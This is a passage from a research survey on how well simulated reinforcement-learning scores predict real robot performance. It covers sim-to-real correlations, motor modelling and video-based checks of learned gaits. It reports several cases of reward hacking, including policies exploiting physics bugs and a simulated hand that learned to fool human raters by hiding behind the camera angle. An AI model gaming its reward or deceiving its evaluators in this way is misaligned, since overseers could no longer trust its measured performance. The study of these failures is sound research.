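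"Sim2Real Predictivity: Does Evaluation in Simulation Predict Real-World Performance?" tested nine models that steered a wheeled robot, the LoCoBot, to a goal using a camera. The simulator used a 3D scan of the real laboratory, so each model faced the same obstacles in both. With the simulator set up as it had been for a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for a score that also rewards short paths. Nine of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the robot, so the competition might have had a different winner on hardware.

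Much of the disagreement came from models exploiting a flaw in the simulator. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas a real LoCoBot stops. Models trained by reward had learned to cut corners by scraping past obstacles, and some of their paths were shorter than the shortest navigable route.

Kadian and colleagues then searched for simulator settings that gave a higher coefficient. A few simple changes raised it from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the path score, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. The new coefficients may be somewhat too high, since the settings were chosen to raise them. Even so, they show that an easily repaired fault can make a simulated ranking nearly useless. Locomotion researchers could use the same procedure with friction or contact stiffness, but they would first need results from real robots for a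 whole set of policies.

### Robot arms

Recent studies of robot arms have found much better agreement between simulated and real scores. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a detailed simulation of a low-cost arm and tested five controllers both in the simulation and on the real arm. Four were networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements, and the fifth was a language model agent. The five controllers ranked in the same order in both settings, although their success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real arm. In *DREAM* (2026), three policies also kept their order on two tasks, but the simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between its simulated results for picking up objects and the results of 752 real trials.

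These studies often add a measure called mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) defines along with the ordinary correlation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. If two policies with real success rates of 60% and 50% swap places in simulation and a third keeps its correct rank, the result is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 7 points. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore adds little to the measure, whereas Spearman's coefficient counts every swap of neighbours equally. Hickok measured zero violation, with a confidence interval that reached 17 points.

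Simulated and real rankings don't always agree. Hickok cites a study of five policies and 1,115 real runs in which the ranking from SIMPLER, a well-known simulated benchmark for robot arms, agreed only weakly with the ranking on real robots. In *AnyRank* (2026), the overall correlation between earlier evaluations and real performance was high when it included one policy whose success rate was far from the rest, but those evaluations gave little guidance about the order of the others. Two other policies were still too close to separate after 50 real trials each.

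Soft objects and sliding contacts make real performance harder to predict from simulation. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, had a robot arm thread a rope through a clip and push a T-shaped block. The correlation between scores in Isaac Lab and scores on the robot was only 0.237 for the rope and 0.649 for the block. A simulator rebuilt from videos of the actual objects and scans of the workspace gave considerably higher correlations.

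### Why walking may be harder to predict

The most important difference is probably how the policies learn. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs only on recordings of a real arm, so the policies could not adapt to the simulator's errors. Those in *SO-101 Bench* did learn from simulated data, but by copying people who operated the simulated arm, and people rarely look for bugs in a physics engine. A locomotion policy trains for millions of steps to increase its simulated reward, including any reward that results from the engine's errors. The navigation models that slid along walls were also trained by reward, and their simulated success rates were almost uninformative until the exploit was removed. No study seems to have compared imitation and reward training on the same robot with everything else equal, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

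Contact errors also affect arms and walking robots differently. An arm bolted to a table can put a block down a centimetre from the intended spot and still succeed. A walking robot pushes off from the ground several times a second, and each step starts from wherever the last one left the body, so a small error in the simulated friction can end in a fall. Many failures of arm policies also have little to do with physics. A policy that reaches for the wrong object will do so in both simulation and reality, which helps the simulated and real rankings agree.

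*LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined the two kinds of task on a Unitree G1 that had to move around and handle objects. Three policies ranked similarly in simulation and on the robot across three matched tasks, but three policies fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The policies tested on the robot had trained on real demonstrations instead of simulated ones, so the result supports comparisons between training methods more than the transfer of a finished policy. It also provides little evidence about whether simulated scores can rank walking controllers, because a separate controller handled balance and leg movement.

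### Other measurements on legged robots

Most recent locomotion studies that report both simulated and hardware results test one policy instead of ranking several. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) ran a single controller on seven humanoids and measured its speed error in simulation and on hardware. The controller completed its tasks on all seven, but its error was larger on hardware for every robot, and the relative increase varied widely. The gap was larger for two full-size robots, which the paper attributes to their gears and looser joints, but two robots about as small as the Unitree G1 also had fairly large gaps. *HuMBLE* makes a similar comparison on three humanoids. These comparisons show how accurate a simulator is for each robot, but not whether the policy with the second-best simulated score would have performed better on hardware.

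*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) replaces the single return with a set of simulated measures. Its four controllers rank in the same order on forward speed error, turning error, joint limits and motor power. This makes the best controller in simulation clear, but it doesn't replace a ranking on hardware, because an error in the simulator can distort all of these measures.

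Rankings are scarce partly for practical reasons. *AGILE* transferred five tasks to real humanoids but had no motion-capture system to track them, so it judged the transfer by whether each robot stayed stable and finished its task. This could show that a policy works, but not which of two working policies follows its commands more closely. A fall can also damage an expensive robot, which discourages people from testing policies they expect to be bad. Mouret and colleagues had assembled their small quadruped from a kit, and its 5,500 real trials added up to about 15 hours of walking.

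## Simulation-trained controllers that work on robots, and what their training added

Few researchers have ranked many walking policies on a robot, but plenty have trained one policy in simulation and got a robot to walk with it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports that nearly all modern locomotion research works this way. Learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous running and falling on a physical robot. The resulting controllers are the strongest evidence that a policy can learn real control skill in a physics engine.

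### The record on hardware

In 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide most of the robots along the course. A year later, more than 100 teams took part. The winner navigated by itself and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record (闫, 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*). Its average speed was about 7 metres per second.

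Sprint times fell just as fast. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot called Tien Kung Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026). It also won a 400-metre final in 38.15 seconds, compared with a winning time of 88.03 seconds a year earlier.

Tien Kung Omni, a smaller humanoid, won its own 400-metre final in 45.66 seconds with its hands held up near its face. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), the engineer Han Gang says that the team had designed a human-style arm swing, but the robot settled into the other posture during reward training in simulation. He says it did so because swinging the arms quickly overloads and heats the shoulder joints. If so, the simulated reward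 must have accounted for joint load in some form, which the article doesn't mention. Whatever the reason, a gait that many people would have taken for a simulator exploit worked on a real robot.

Endurance has also improved. Live Science's *South Korean 'robot dog' became first to run a marathon* reports that RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, completed a hilly road marathon on a single battery charge in November 2024. It took 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds, an average of 2.7 metres per second. The robot learned its gait through reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards for setting its feet down softly and for avoiding slips and overheating. But the controller deserves only part of the credit. Krywko, in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, also lists lighter legs, more efficient motor electronics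 and a bigger battery, and a person steered the robot by remote control.

Failure rates are much harder to find than records. According to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026), a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance after the finish and crashed. The Unitree G1 policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with learned attacks still failed in 15% of trials on stairs. Race winners are the best of many entries, so their times show what is possible but not how often simulated training works.

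### Minitaur: motors and delays

Two older projects show most clearly what it took to get this far, because their developers removed parts of the method and measured the damage. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors, in the Bullet engine. Their reward was

$$r = \text{distance moved forward} - 0.008\,\Delta t\,\lvert \tau \cdot \dot q \rvert$$

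where $\tau$ is the list of motor torques, $\dot q$ the list of motor speeds and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. The second term is the energy used. This is very close to HalfCheetah's reward, which also pays for distance and charges a little for effort.

With Bullet's default settings, the algorithm learned a slow walk, and the real robot fell over at once. Tan and colleagues then made these changes:

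1. They took a Minitaur apart, weighed and measured the pieces, and corrected the simulated body.
2. They replaced the motor model. Bullet's default calculates whatever force will satisfy the motor's target at the end of the time step, whereas a real motor controller reacts to the angle it measures now. Settings that are stable in Bullet can therefore make a real motor oscillate. The new model worked out the torque from the voltage and included the way torque levels off at high currents.
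3. They added delay. On the robot, 15 to 19 milliseconds pass between a command from the main computer and the sensor reading that shows its effect, but Bullet's feedback is instant.
4. They varied the physics during training, for example mass by 20% either way, inertia by 50% and delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds, or else pushed the simulated robot at random.
5. For trotting, they cut the policy's inputs from 12 numbers to four: the body's roll and pitch, and how fast each was changing.

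To find out which changes mattered, the researchers trained 100 trotting controllers for each version of the method, picked the three with the highest simulated returns, and ran each one three times on the robot. The top three from the original simulator scored well in simulation but did badly on the robot, even when training had included random pushes. With the improved simulator and random pushes, the returns in simulation and on the robot were similar. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay made the controllers fail.

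Controllers that sensed 12 numbers earned higher returns in simulation than those that sensed four, but lower returns on the robot, so choosing by simulated return would have favoured the design that transferred worse. Tan and colleagues think the extra inputs gave the policy more simulator detail to overfit to. Randomized training lowered the average return across a range of simulated conditions but improved transfer to the robot. The group that did best on the robot combined randomization with four inputs, and in all nine runs it trotted more than three metres and stayed up for the full six seconds.

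### ANYmal: a network that imitates a motor

Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, so a few equations describe them well. The 32-kilogram ANYmal has gears and springs between each motor and its joint, and several layers of control software. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) spent more than a week tuning a physical model of this system without much success, so they trained a small neural network to imitate the system instead.

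The network predicts a joint's torque from the joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, both now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds. Less than four minutes of recordings from the real robot gave more than a million training examples, because all 12 joints use the same type of motor. During policy training, the physics engine calculates the motion of the rigid parts and the network supplies the torques.

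The network's average torque error was 0.74 newton-metres on recordings held back for testing, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that delivers any torque instantly. The errors rose to 0.97 for the network and 5.74 for the ideal model on recordings of the trained policies walking. Theory predicts some increase, because a policy takes the body to states that the original data covered less well.

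Policies trained with the ideal motor or the hand-tuned model made the real robot's legs shake violently, and it fell before completing a step. The policy trained with the network walked for five minutes without failing. It followed speed commands with an average error of 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best existing controller on the same robot. A second policy reached 1.5 metres per second, beating ANYmal's record by 25%, and a third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen poses tested.

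When simulations include these corrections, they can predict speed fairly well:

| Robot and gait | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, galloping | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Minitaur, trotting | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| ANYmal, running | 1.58 | 1.50 |

Raffin and colleagues trained a SAC policy without a model of the motors' dynamics, and it lost almost all its speed on the robot.

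Hwangbo and colleagues also had to complicate the reward. With small penalties on torque and joint speed, the policies moved unnaturally, and with large ones they stood still. So the team multiplied all the penalties by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose toward 1, which let the robot learn to move before it learned to move gently. The factor followed $k_{j+1} = k_j^{0.997}$, which gives about 0.94 after 1,000 rounds of training.

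Even in this much better simulator, return did not always predict performance on the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues found that two policies whose networks used different activation functions (the curve each artificial neuron applies to its input) could perform similarly in simulation and very differently on the robot. They suspect that functions without an upper limit let the policy issue extreme commands in states it never encountered in training.

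### Fitting, varying and penalizing

Engineers still use learned motor models. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes one for the Unitree Go1 and reports significant transfer problems before the model was introduced. But this method needs torque measurements, which many robots can't provide.

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted eight physical parameters in the simulator instead, two for joint friction and six for the torque that the knee motors can deliver at each speed. They trained a policy for Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot, ran it on the robot, and recorded the joint angles, joint speeds and commands. They then used a search to adjust the parameters until the simulated recordings resembled the real ones. They compared only how often each value occurred, not the order of events, because even a good simulation soon drifts out of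 step with a real run. Finally, they trained a new policy in the adjusted simulator.

After the adjustment, Spot's top speed rose from about 3.7 metres per second to 5.2, compared with 1.6 for the robot's standard controller. In the faster gait, all four feet are briefly off the ground at once, which had failed on the robot before the adjustment. Miller and colleagues also changed the reward weights slightly between the two policies, so the new parameters may not account for the whole gain. But the robot's knee movements also matched the simulation better than before, as one would expect if the parameters were responsible.

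Domain randomization covers what engineers can't measure or keep constant. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) gives typical ranges for a quadruped: friction within 30% of its normal value, motor strength within 10%, a load of up to 5 kilograms, and a delay of up to 15 milliseconds. Which quantities need randomizing depends on the movement. In *Barkour* (2023), a project on quadruped agility, randomizing a standard set left a clear gap between simulation and the robot for jumps and slopes at more than 2 metres per second. For those movements, it proved critical to also vary the torso's inertia, the motor model and the joints' static friction. Miller and colleagues randomized ground friction and the robot's mass but kept joint friction and torque limits fixed, because they had already fitted them.

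Rewards have changed more than anything else since the Gym tasks. Modern training usually rewards the policy for following a commanded velocity that changes. Miller and colleagues sampled forward speeds from −2 to 5.5 metres per second, along with sideways speeds and turning rates. A policy that could only run forward as fast as possible would get the top score on HalfCheetah but do badly on most of these commands.

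Most of these rewards also include an action-rate penalty, which charges for the change in the motor commands from one step to the next:

$$r_t = \text{tracking}_t - w\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2 - \dots$$

HalfCheetah's effort penalty is the same for a motor that flips between −1 and 1 at every step as for one held steadily at full power, because the squared command is 1 in both cases. The action-rate term subtracts 4 points per step (times the weight) for the first motor and nothing for the second. It therefore discourages the rapid switching that Seyde and colleagues found in top-scoring simulated policies, and that ruined SAC's walk on a real quadruped.

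Humanoids may need even more guidance. Dai and colleagues trained a G1 policy, guided by a simple walking model, to cross stepping stones and compared it with a baseline, PPO trained on the manufacturer's public reward. The baseline ended up standing still. When given initial training on flat ground, it crossed 56% of the hardest courses with level stones, while the guided policy crossed all of them. The baseline never succeeded on stones of varying height, though it had trained only on level ones. The guided policy then crossed real stones without further tuning, including a course with stones of unfamiliar depths. A motion-capture system tracked the robot and the software had a map of the course in advance, so the result shows good footwork and balance but not an ability to find the stones unaided. The paper gives no success rate for the hardware.

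### Apollo: learning first in the wrong physics

Realistic motors and delays are important, but Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that including them from the start can make learning harder, especially for large humanoids. They work on Apollo, a humanoid built by Apptronik.

Their argument is about scale. Policies usually output target angles, and the joint controllers that turn these into torques have a stiffness $K_p$ (torque per unit of error). A heavier robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up. Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that the required stiffness grows with mass times height. If every dimension of a robot increases by a factor $c$, its mass grows by $c^3$, so

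$$K_p \propto c^4, \qquad \tau_{\max} \propto c^3, \qquad \frac{K_p}{\tau_{\max}} \propto c$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the largest torque the motors can deliver, which grows roughly with their volume.

Early in training, the algorithm explores by choosing target angles at random. If a typical random target requires 60% of the available torque on a small robot, the same angle requires 120% on a robot twice as tall, so the motors hit their limit and many different commands have the same effect. Small robots instead tend to stutter when they explore, and the stuttering soon turns into quick steps. Lowering the stiffness makes learning easier on a large robot, but then the policy won't transfer to the hardware.

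Morgenstein and colleagues get around this by separating the motion from the commands that produce it:

1. They train a policy in a simplified Isaac Lab model of Apollo with soft joints, no joint friction, no delay, and no limits on torque or joint speed.
2. At the same time, they train a second network, the forward model, to predict the robot's joint angles, body positions and foot contacts one step ahead.
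3. They freeze the forward model and train a new policy in a MuJoCo model that they have checked extensively against the real robot. This policy earns reward for reproducing the predicted motion, with the stiff joints and realistic dynamics of the hardware.
4. They run the second policy on Apollo without further training.

The real robot could not use the first policy's commands because they require motors that don't exist, but the motion was good enough to copy. High return in unrealistic physics can therefore indicate a useful gait even when the policy is not a usable controller. Turning the gait into a usable controller took a second round of training in more realistic physics. Hwangbo and colleagues had solved a similar problem by relaxing the penalties early in training, whereas this method relaxes the physics.

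There is little evidence so far that realism hinders learning. The paper is a position paper with a single case study, and it reports no failure rate on the robot. It shows that the indirect approach works, but without a comparison policy trained directly in the MuJoCo model, it doesn't show how much worse training directly would have been. The claim that heavy domain randomization has gone out of use also looks too strong, because the 2026 projects on the G1 and the Go1 both randomized their simulators.

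### From walking robots to benchmark scores

These successes suggest a simple argument: robots trained in simulation can walk, so simulated return measures control competence. The premise is true, and it rules out the most sceptical position, that policies trained on simulated reward learn nothing but the quirks of an engine. The conclusion needs more, because the people who built these controllers changed almost everything that goes into a benchmark score:

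| | HalfCheetah | Minitaur | ANYmal | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | distance | distance | following commands | following commands |
| Motors | exact torque, no delay | measured model, delay | network trained on robot data | parameters fitted to robot data |
| Physics varied in training | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Method revised after robot tests | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests on the robot also helped shape some of these controllers (last row). Tan and colleagues reduced the policy's inputs after some of their trotting controllers failed on the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues raised the success rate for getting up to 100% by loosening a limit on joint speed after the first attempts. Miller and colleagues made a robot test part of their method. Engineers may also try several finished checkpoints on the robot and keep the one that walks best. A controller developed this way has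 good evidence behind it, but much of that evidence comes from the robot rather than from simulation.

The Minitaur project complicates the usual criticism of the benchmarks. Its reward was nearly the standard one, and it produced a good gallop once the simulator modeled the motors and delays correctly. Rewarding distance can therefore produce a real gait, at least for a small robot running straight ahead on a flat floor. But the project also provides the clearest counterexample to the claim that high returns measure competence, because the three controllers with the highest returns out of 100 did badly on the robot when the simulator was wrong. The successes are much stronger evidence that simulation is useful for training than that the standard score measures competence.

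A defender of the benchmarks can reply that the algorithms used to train these controllers were first tried out on the benchmarks. TRPO and PPO were used to train simulated figures to walk before they were used for robots. Hwangbo and colleagues trained every policy using TRPO with the default settings from that earlier work, and Tan, Miller, Dai, Morgenstein and their colleagues all used PPO. This supports claim (d), that an algorithm that does well on the benchmarks is a good one for other problems, and it would be strange to call the benchmark tasks useless.

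But Hwangbo and colleagues said they chose TRPO because it needs almost no tuning, and Tan and colleagues said they chose PPO because it is stable and runs easily on many simulations at once. These reasons have little to do with high scores. The benchmarks helped to show that these algorithms worked at all, but anyone choosing among working algorithms by return would have had reason to avoid PPO, which ranks low on both Gym and the DeepMind suite.

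## Watching rollout videos

The easiest way to check a high return is to watch the policy move. A researcher records a few rollouts (runs of the policy from start to finish) on video and judges whether the body moves as intended. This takes a few minutes and requires no robot or second physics engine.

### What a viewer can see

A viewer notices immediately when a body slides, shakes, moves on its back or stands still to collect the survival bonus. The learning curve of a Swimmer that curls up and flails rises and levels off like a successful one, and only a replay shows that it never learned to swim. Because of failures like this, Henderson and colleagues concluded that papers should show "not only returns but demonstrations of the learned policy in action".

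Videos also help explain low scores. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) warned that algorithms can get stuck on policies that stay at the starting point or dive slowly forward, because the reward penalizes both effort and falling. Both policies have poor returns but need different remedies, and a viewer can tell them apart within seconds. Irpan shows a similar failure on Reacher, a task in which a two-link arm should move its tip to a target. In one run, the initial network happened to produce extreme commands, so the arm spun at high speed and the policy never learned to stop it.

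Irpan remarks that we can call the cheetah running on its back dumb only because we see it from outside and already know that running on its feet is better. Viewers can judge the part of the task that the reward formula left out, so video is good for finding failures that nobody thought to measure.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of such surprises. In one, researchers were searching for as many different humanoid gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had removed the rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The search found a gait in which the feet almost never touched the ground, though the researchers had assumed that a value of zero for both feet was impossible. The humanoid fell over immediately and then pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. In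 another account, from a project on the video game StarCraft II, rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the trained agents were running out of the area they controlled, which handed their units to the game's own, fairly competent AI.

Once someone has seen a failure, a simple number can often detect it. *PhySA*, a study of humanoid gaits, includes a policy trained with Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the reward formula. After 2.6 million steps, this policy had the highest average return of the four compared, at 879, while plain PPO had 667. It earned 4.73 points per step, close to the 5 points for staying upright. In later versions from three training runs, the legs moved quickly but the body finished all 150 episodes within 3 millimetres of where it had started. A viewer would notice this immediately,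 and measuring the distance covered would also reveal it.

### Forces, vibrations and rare falls

Viewers can't tell from a video whether the humanoid's hip glide would work on a real floor or needs less friction than any real floor has.

Videos also don't show motor effort. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people trained the Gym bodies by choosing between short clips. The researchers removed the penalty for large torques from these tasks because viewers can't see torques, so the penalty would not represent their preferences. A viewer therefore can't distinguish a relaxed gait from one in which opposing forces nearly cancel out.

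Video can hide very fast vibrations or make them look harmless. Gym's Humanoid receives new commands every 0.015 seconds, so if a motor reversed direction at every step, the joint would shake about 33 times a second. A 30-frame-per-second video captures roughly one frame per shake, each at a slightly different point in the cycle, so the joint would seem to wobble only about three times a second. The same effect makes wheels in films appear to turn slowly backwards. The body's inertia may also make the shaking too small to see, though such shaking could still ruin a real motor.

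Contact errors are often small as well. A foot that sinks a few millimetres into the floor looks normal from a few metres away, even if the engine's response to the overlap is propelling the body. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found that none of the papers it covered reported how far the simulated hand sank into the object it was holding, as measured in the physics engine the policy ran in. The survey adds that the engines do not prevent people from measuring this.

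Watching a few episodes can easily miss rare failures. If a policy falls in 5% of episodes, someone who watches three has an 86% chance of seeing no fall, and someone who watches ten still has a 60% chance. It takes 59 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. For episodes as long as HalfCheetah's, that is 49 minutes of video, which few people will watch for every policy.

### Proficient until pushed

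Rajeswaran and colleagues give the clearest example of a careful visual check that missed a serious weakness. To compare how quickly different policies learned the Gym tasks, they set a target return for each body, such as 4,390 for the walker. They checked these targets by watching policies that had reached them, and "visually verified" that the policies were proficient. They later report in the same paper that small pushes made the walker fall and that it could not get up.

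The visual check wasn't careless, but the episodes in the videos had the same narrow range of starting states and lack of disturbances as the ones that produced the score. When a video and a return come from the same few situations, they can agree perfectly without showing how well the policy balances.

As a remedy, Rajeswaran and colleagues used interactive tests, in which a viewer could push and rotate the simulated body to get a better sense of how the policy fails. They describe this as a step toward a test of robustness, not necessarily the ultimate one. Each viewer chooses when and where to push, so two people may form different opinions of the same policy.

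### Which run made it into the video

Papers and project pages usually show videos of one or two policies per task, which hides the variation between random seeds. Irpan reports that on a very simple task, balancing a pendulum, seven of ten runs with the same settings succeeded. In a published experiment on a version of HalfCheetah with sparser rewards, about a quarter of the runs got almost no reward.

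Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly. They also criticized reporting only the best few of several runs, and a video of the best run is the extreme case of this. If an algorithm produces a good gait in 30% of its runs, someone who trains it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one good gait to show. The video would be genuine but would give a badly wrong impression of the algorithm.

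This matters most for claim (d), that the algorithm is good. A video of one policy is fair evidence for a claim about that policy, provided nobody picked out its best episodes.

### People as measuring instruments

Most visual checks are one researcher's impression. Treating human judgement as a measurement requires several raters and an estimate of how well they agree. Few studies of simulated gaits seem to do this.

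The closest example concerns a simulated hand. *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) asked 116 people which of two videos looked more natural. One policy had earned extra reward for imitating recorded human motion and the other had not. Both clips in a pair started from the same conditions, and the researchers randomly chose which one appeared on the left. For hand claps, the answers were:

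| Answer | Smooth clips | Clips with obvious jerks |
|---|---|---|
| Without imitation looks much more natural | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Without imitation looks more natural | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Both the same | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| With imitation looks more natural | 41.9% | 49.1% |
| With imitation looks much more natural | 52.3% | 30.2% |

The study's main result is the preference, but the table also shows roughly how often people agreed. Two answers picked at random favour the same side (or both call it a tie) about 89% of the time for the smooth clips and about 65% for the jerky ones. Agreement would probably be lower for two competent walkers, because the difference between the hands was easy to spot. In the last column, 79% of answers still favoured the imitating policy when its motion was visibly jerky, so people seem to judge naturalness by more than smoothness.

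*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* offers indirect evidence that people can judge roughly what the return measures from short clips of Gym's simulated bodies, at least when they know what to look for. Raters compared pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and usually took 3 to 5 seconds per pair. After 700 comparisons per task, the policies earned nearly as much of the standard reward as policies trained on that reward directly. Human answers were between half as useful and fully as useful as answers computed from the standard reward.

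But the instructions determined what the raters looked for. The only criterion for the cheetah was moving to the right as fast as possible, so a rater following the instructions would have preferred a fast cheetah on its back to a slower one on its feet. For Ant, the raters were told to prioritize standing upright, and the resulting policies did better than those trained on computed answers. An agreement figure would therefore mean little without the question the raters answered. The researchers also found that people answered more consistently when comparing two clips than when scoring each separately, which is a good reason to avoid marks out of ten.

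### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by three researchers on the same project, shows a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People rated its behaviour from video, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

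The policy was rewarded for viewers' approval, so it could exploit the flat image as it could exploit a bug in a physics engine. Approval earned the same reward whether it came from a real grasp or from the camera angle. The policy could learn this behavior without any intent to deceive.

Watching a finished policy is safer if its training reward did not depend on how it looked, because training then did not select for appearance. But a researcher who trains 20 policies and keeps the one with the nicest video is still selecting for it.

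### Asking a model to watch

Human raters are slow, so some researchers now use vision-language models to rate the videos. *PhySA* tested whether such models can judge a humanoid's gait and found that they tended to score jerkier motion higher.

The researchers showed about 100 clips of Gym's Humanoid to each of four models, which rated the motion from 0 to 10. The ratings correlated positively with joint acceleration, which measures how abruptly the joints speed up and slow down. The correlations were 0.82 and 0.49 for two versions of GPT-4o, 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a mean of 0.66. The researchers suggest that the models interpret large, energetic movements as confident and small, smooth ones as stiff, but did not test this explanation.

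The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the clips came from only two sets of training conditions, one of which produced much jerkier motion. If the models favored the jerkier policy for its posture or stride length, the pooled clips would show a positive correlation even if jerkiness itself had no effect.

Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained policies to hold the torso upright and swing the arms symmetrically, without discouraging jerky motion. When these cosmetic goals had the highest weight, joint acceleration was almost five times as high as with the researchers' own method, but the average scores were nearly equal, at 5.01 and 4.92. Rougher motion therefore doesn't always score higher. The models' scores are still a poor measure of smoothness, though, since they barely changed with an almost fivefold difference in acceleration.

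The models' agreement with each other is also hard to interpret. When the researchers averaged the scores for each training condition, rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.49 to 0.94. For single clips, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was −0.008. The low alpha may partly reflect some models scoring consistently higher than others, which alpha counts as disagreement. If two models scored the same clips and their scores correlated with joint acceleration at 0.82 and 0.71, those scores must correlate with each other at 0.18 or higher. Either way, a single score from one model is a poor basis for judging a clip.

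### Rewarding the model's approval

The researchers then used the score as part of the reward. Every 200,000 training steps, GPT-4o rated a 12-frame clip. The software averaged the new score with earlier ones and added

$$0.5\left(\frac{\text{score}}{10} - 0.5\right)$$

to the reward at every step until the next rating. When they added only this term, joint acceleration rose by 136% over eight training runs, and the motion scored higher on all four of the model's scales.

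The jerky movement doesn't show that the policy learned to get a high score from the model, as the grasping robot did from its viewer. The bonus was the same at every step. A score of 6 added 0.05 points to a good stride and to a stumble alike, so the algorithm had no direct way to learn which movements had raised the score. As the paper explains, a constant bonus only changes how much it is worth to stay upright. When the researchers used the full method and made the term four times as large, nothing they measured changed significantly over 30 pairs of runs. The 136% increase is still a reason not to reward such a score without a separate check on smoothness.

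The full method kept smoothness separate. At the end of each quarter of training, a program checked the training records and could change the penalties, for example by charging more for effort at fast-moving joints. The comparisons with other methods gave these changes in joint acceleration:

| Comparison | Training runs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, against a method that uses a model's score directly | 1 | −59.5% |
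| The same comparison, repeated from scratch | 3 | −7.2% |
| MuJoCo, against plain PPO, after 2.6 million steps | 3 | −25.7% |
| Isaac Lab, same humanoid | 3 | −2.2% |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness term 50 times as large | 5 | −1.0% |
| Unitree G1, original settings | 3 | +3.4% |
| Unitree G1, corrected settings | 3 | −1.7% |

The large gain in the first row came from a single run, and the repeat was compatible with no effect (p = 0.45). None of the Isaac Lab or G1 results in the table was significant either. The original G1 settings gave a survival bonus for keeping the torso above 1.1 metres, but the G1's torso is only 0.79 metres high when it stands, so it could never earn the bonus. Fixing this and trying 38 combinations of settings didn't recover the gain.

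The researchers attribute the failure in Isaac Lab mainly to how the engines advance time. When they retrained in MuJoCo with a coarser time step, joint acceleration was almost five times as high. This measure therefore depends heavily on the time step, and its values can't be compared across engines unless their time steps match. But the gain in the repeated runs was only 7.2%, so there may have been little to transfer.

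All of these humanoids were also poor walkers. In the single long run, the full method's episodes averaged 123.5 steps, or 1.9 seconds, before the humanoid fell. In the comparison with plain PPO, the full method averaged 73.7 steps and PPO averaged 126.9, so the smoother policy fell sooner. Their average returns were 322 and 667, respectively, while standing still for a full episode would earn about 5,000. The study therefore provides little evidence about how vision-language models would judge the high-scoring policies at issue in the benchmark debate.

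### Turning a video into evidence

These failures suggest a procedure that would make visual inspection more than an anecdote:

1. Write down the intended gait before anyone watches, including whether the body must stay on its feet. Otherwise raters will judge speed, as the cheetah's instructions told them to.
2. Include every training run, and let a random number generator choose the episodes. Ten runs with five HalfCheetah episodes each make about 42 minutes of video.
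3. Add episodes with pushes and unusual starting poses, chosen in advance, and label them separately.
4. Show policies side by side from matching starts, in random order, to raters who don't know the returns or which method produced which clip.
5. Use at least two camera angles and some slow motion.
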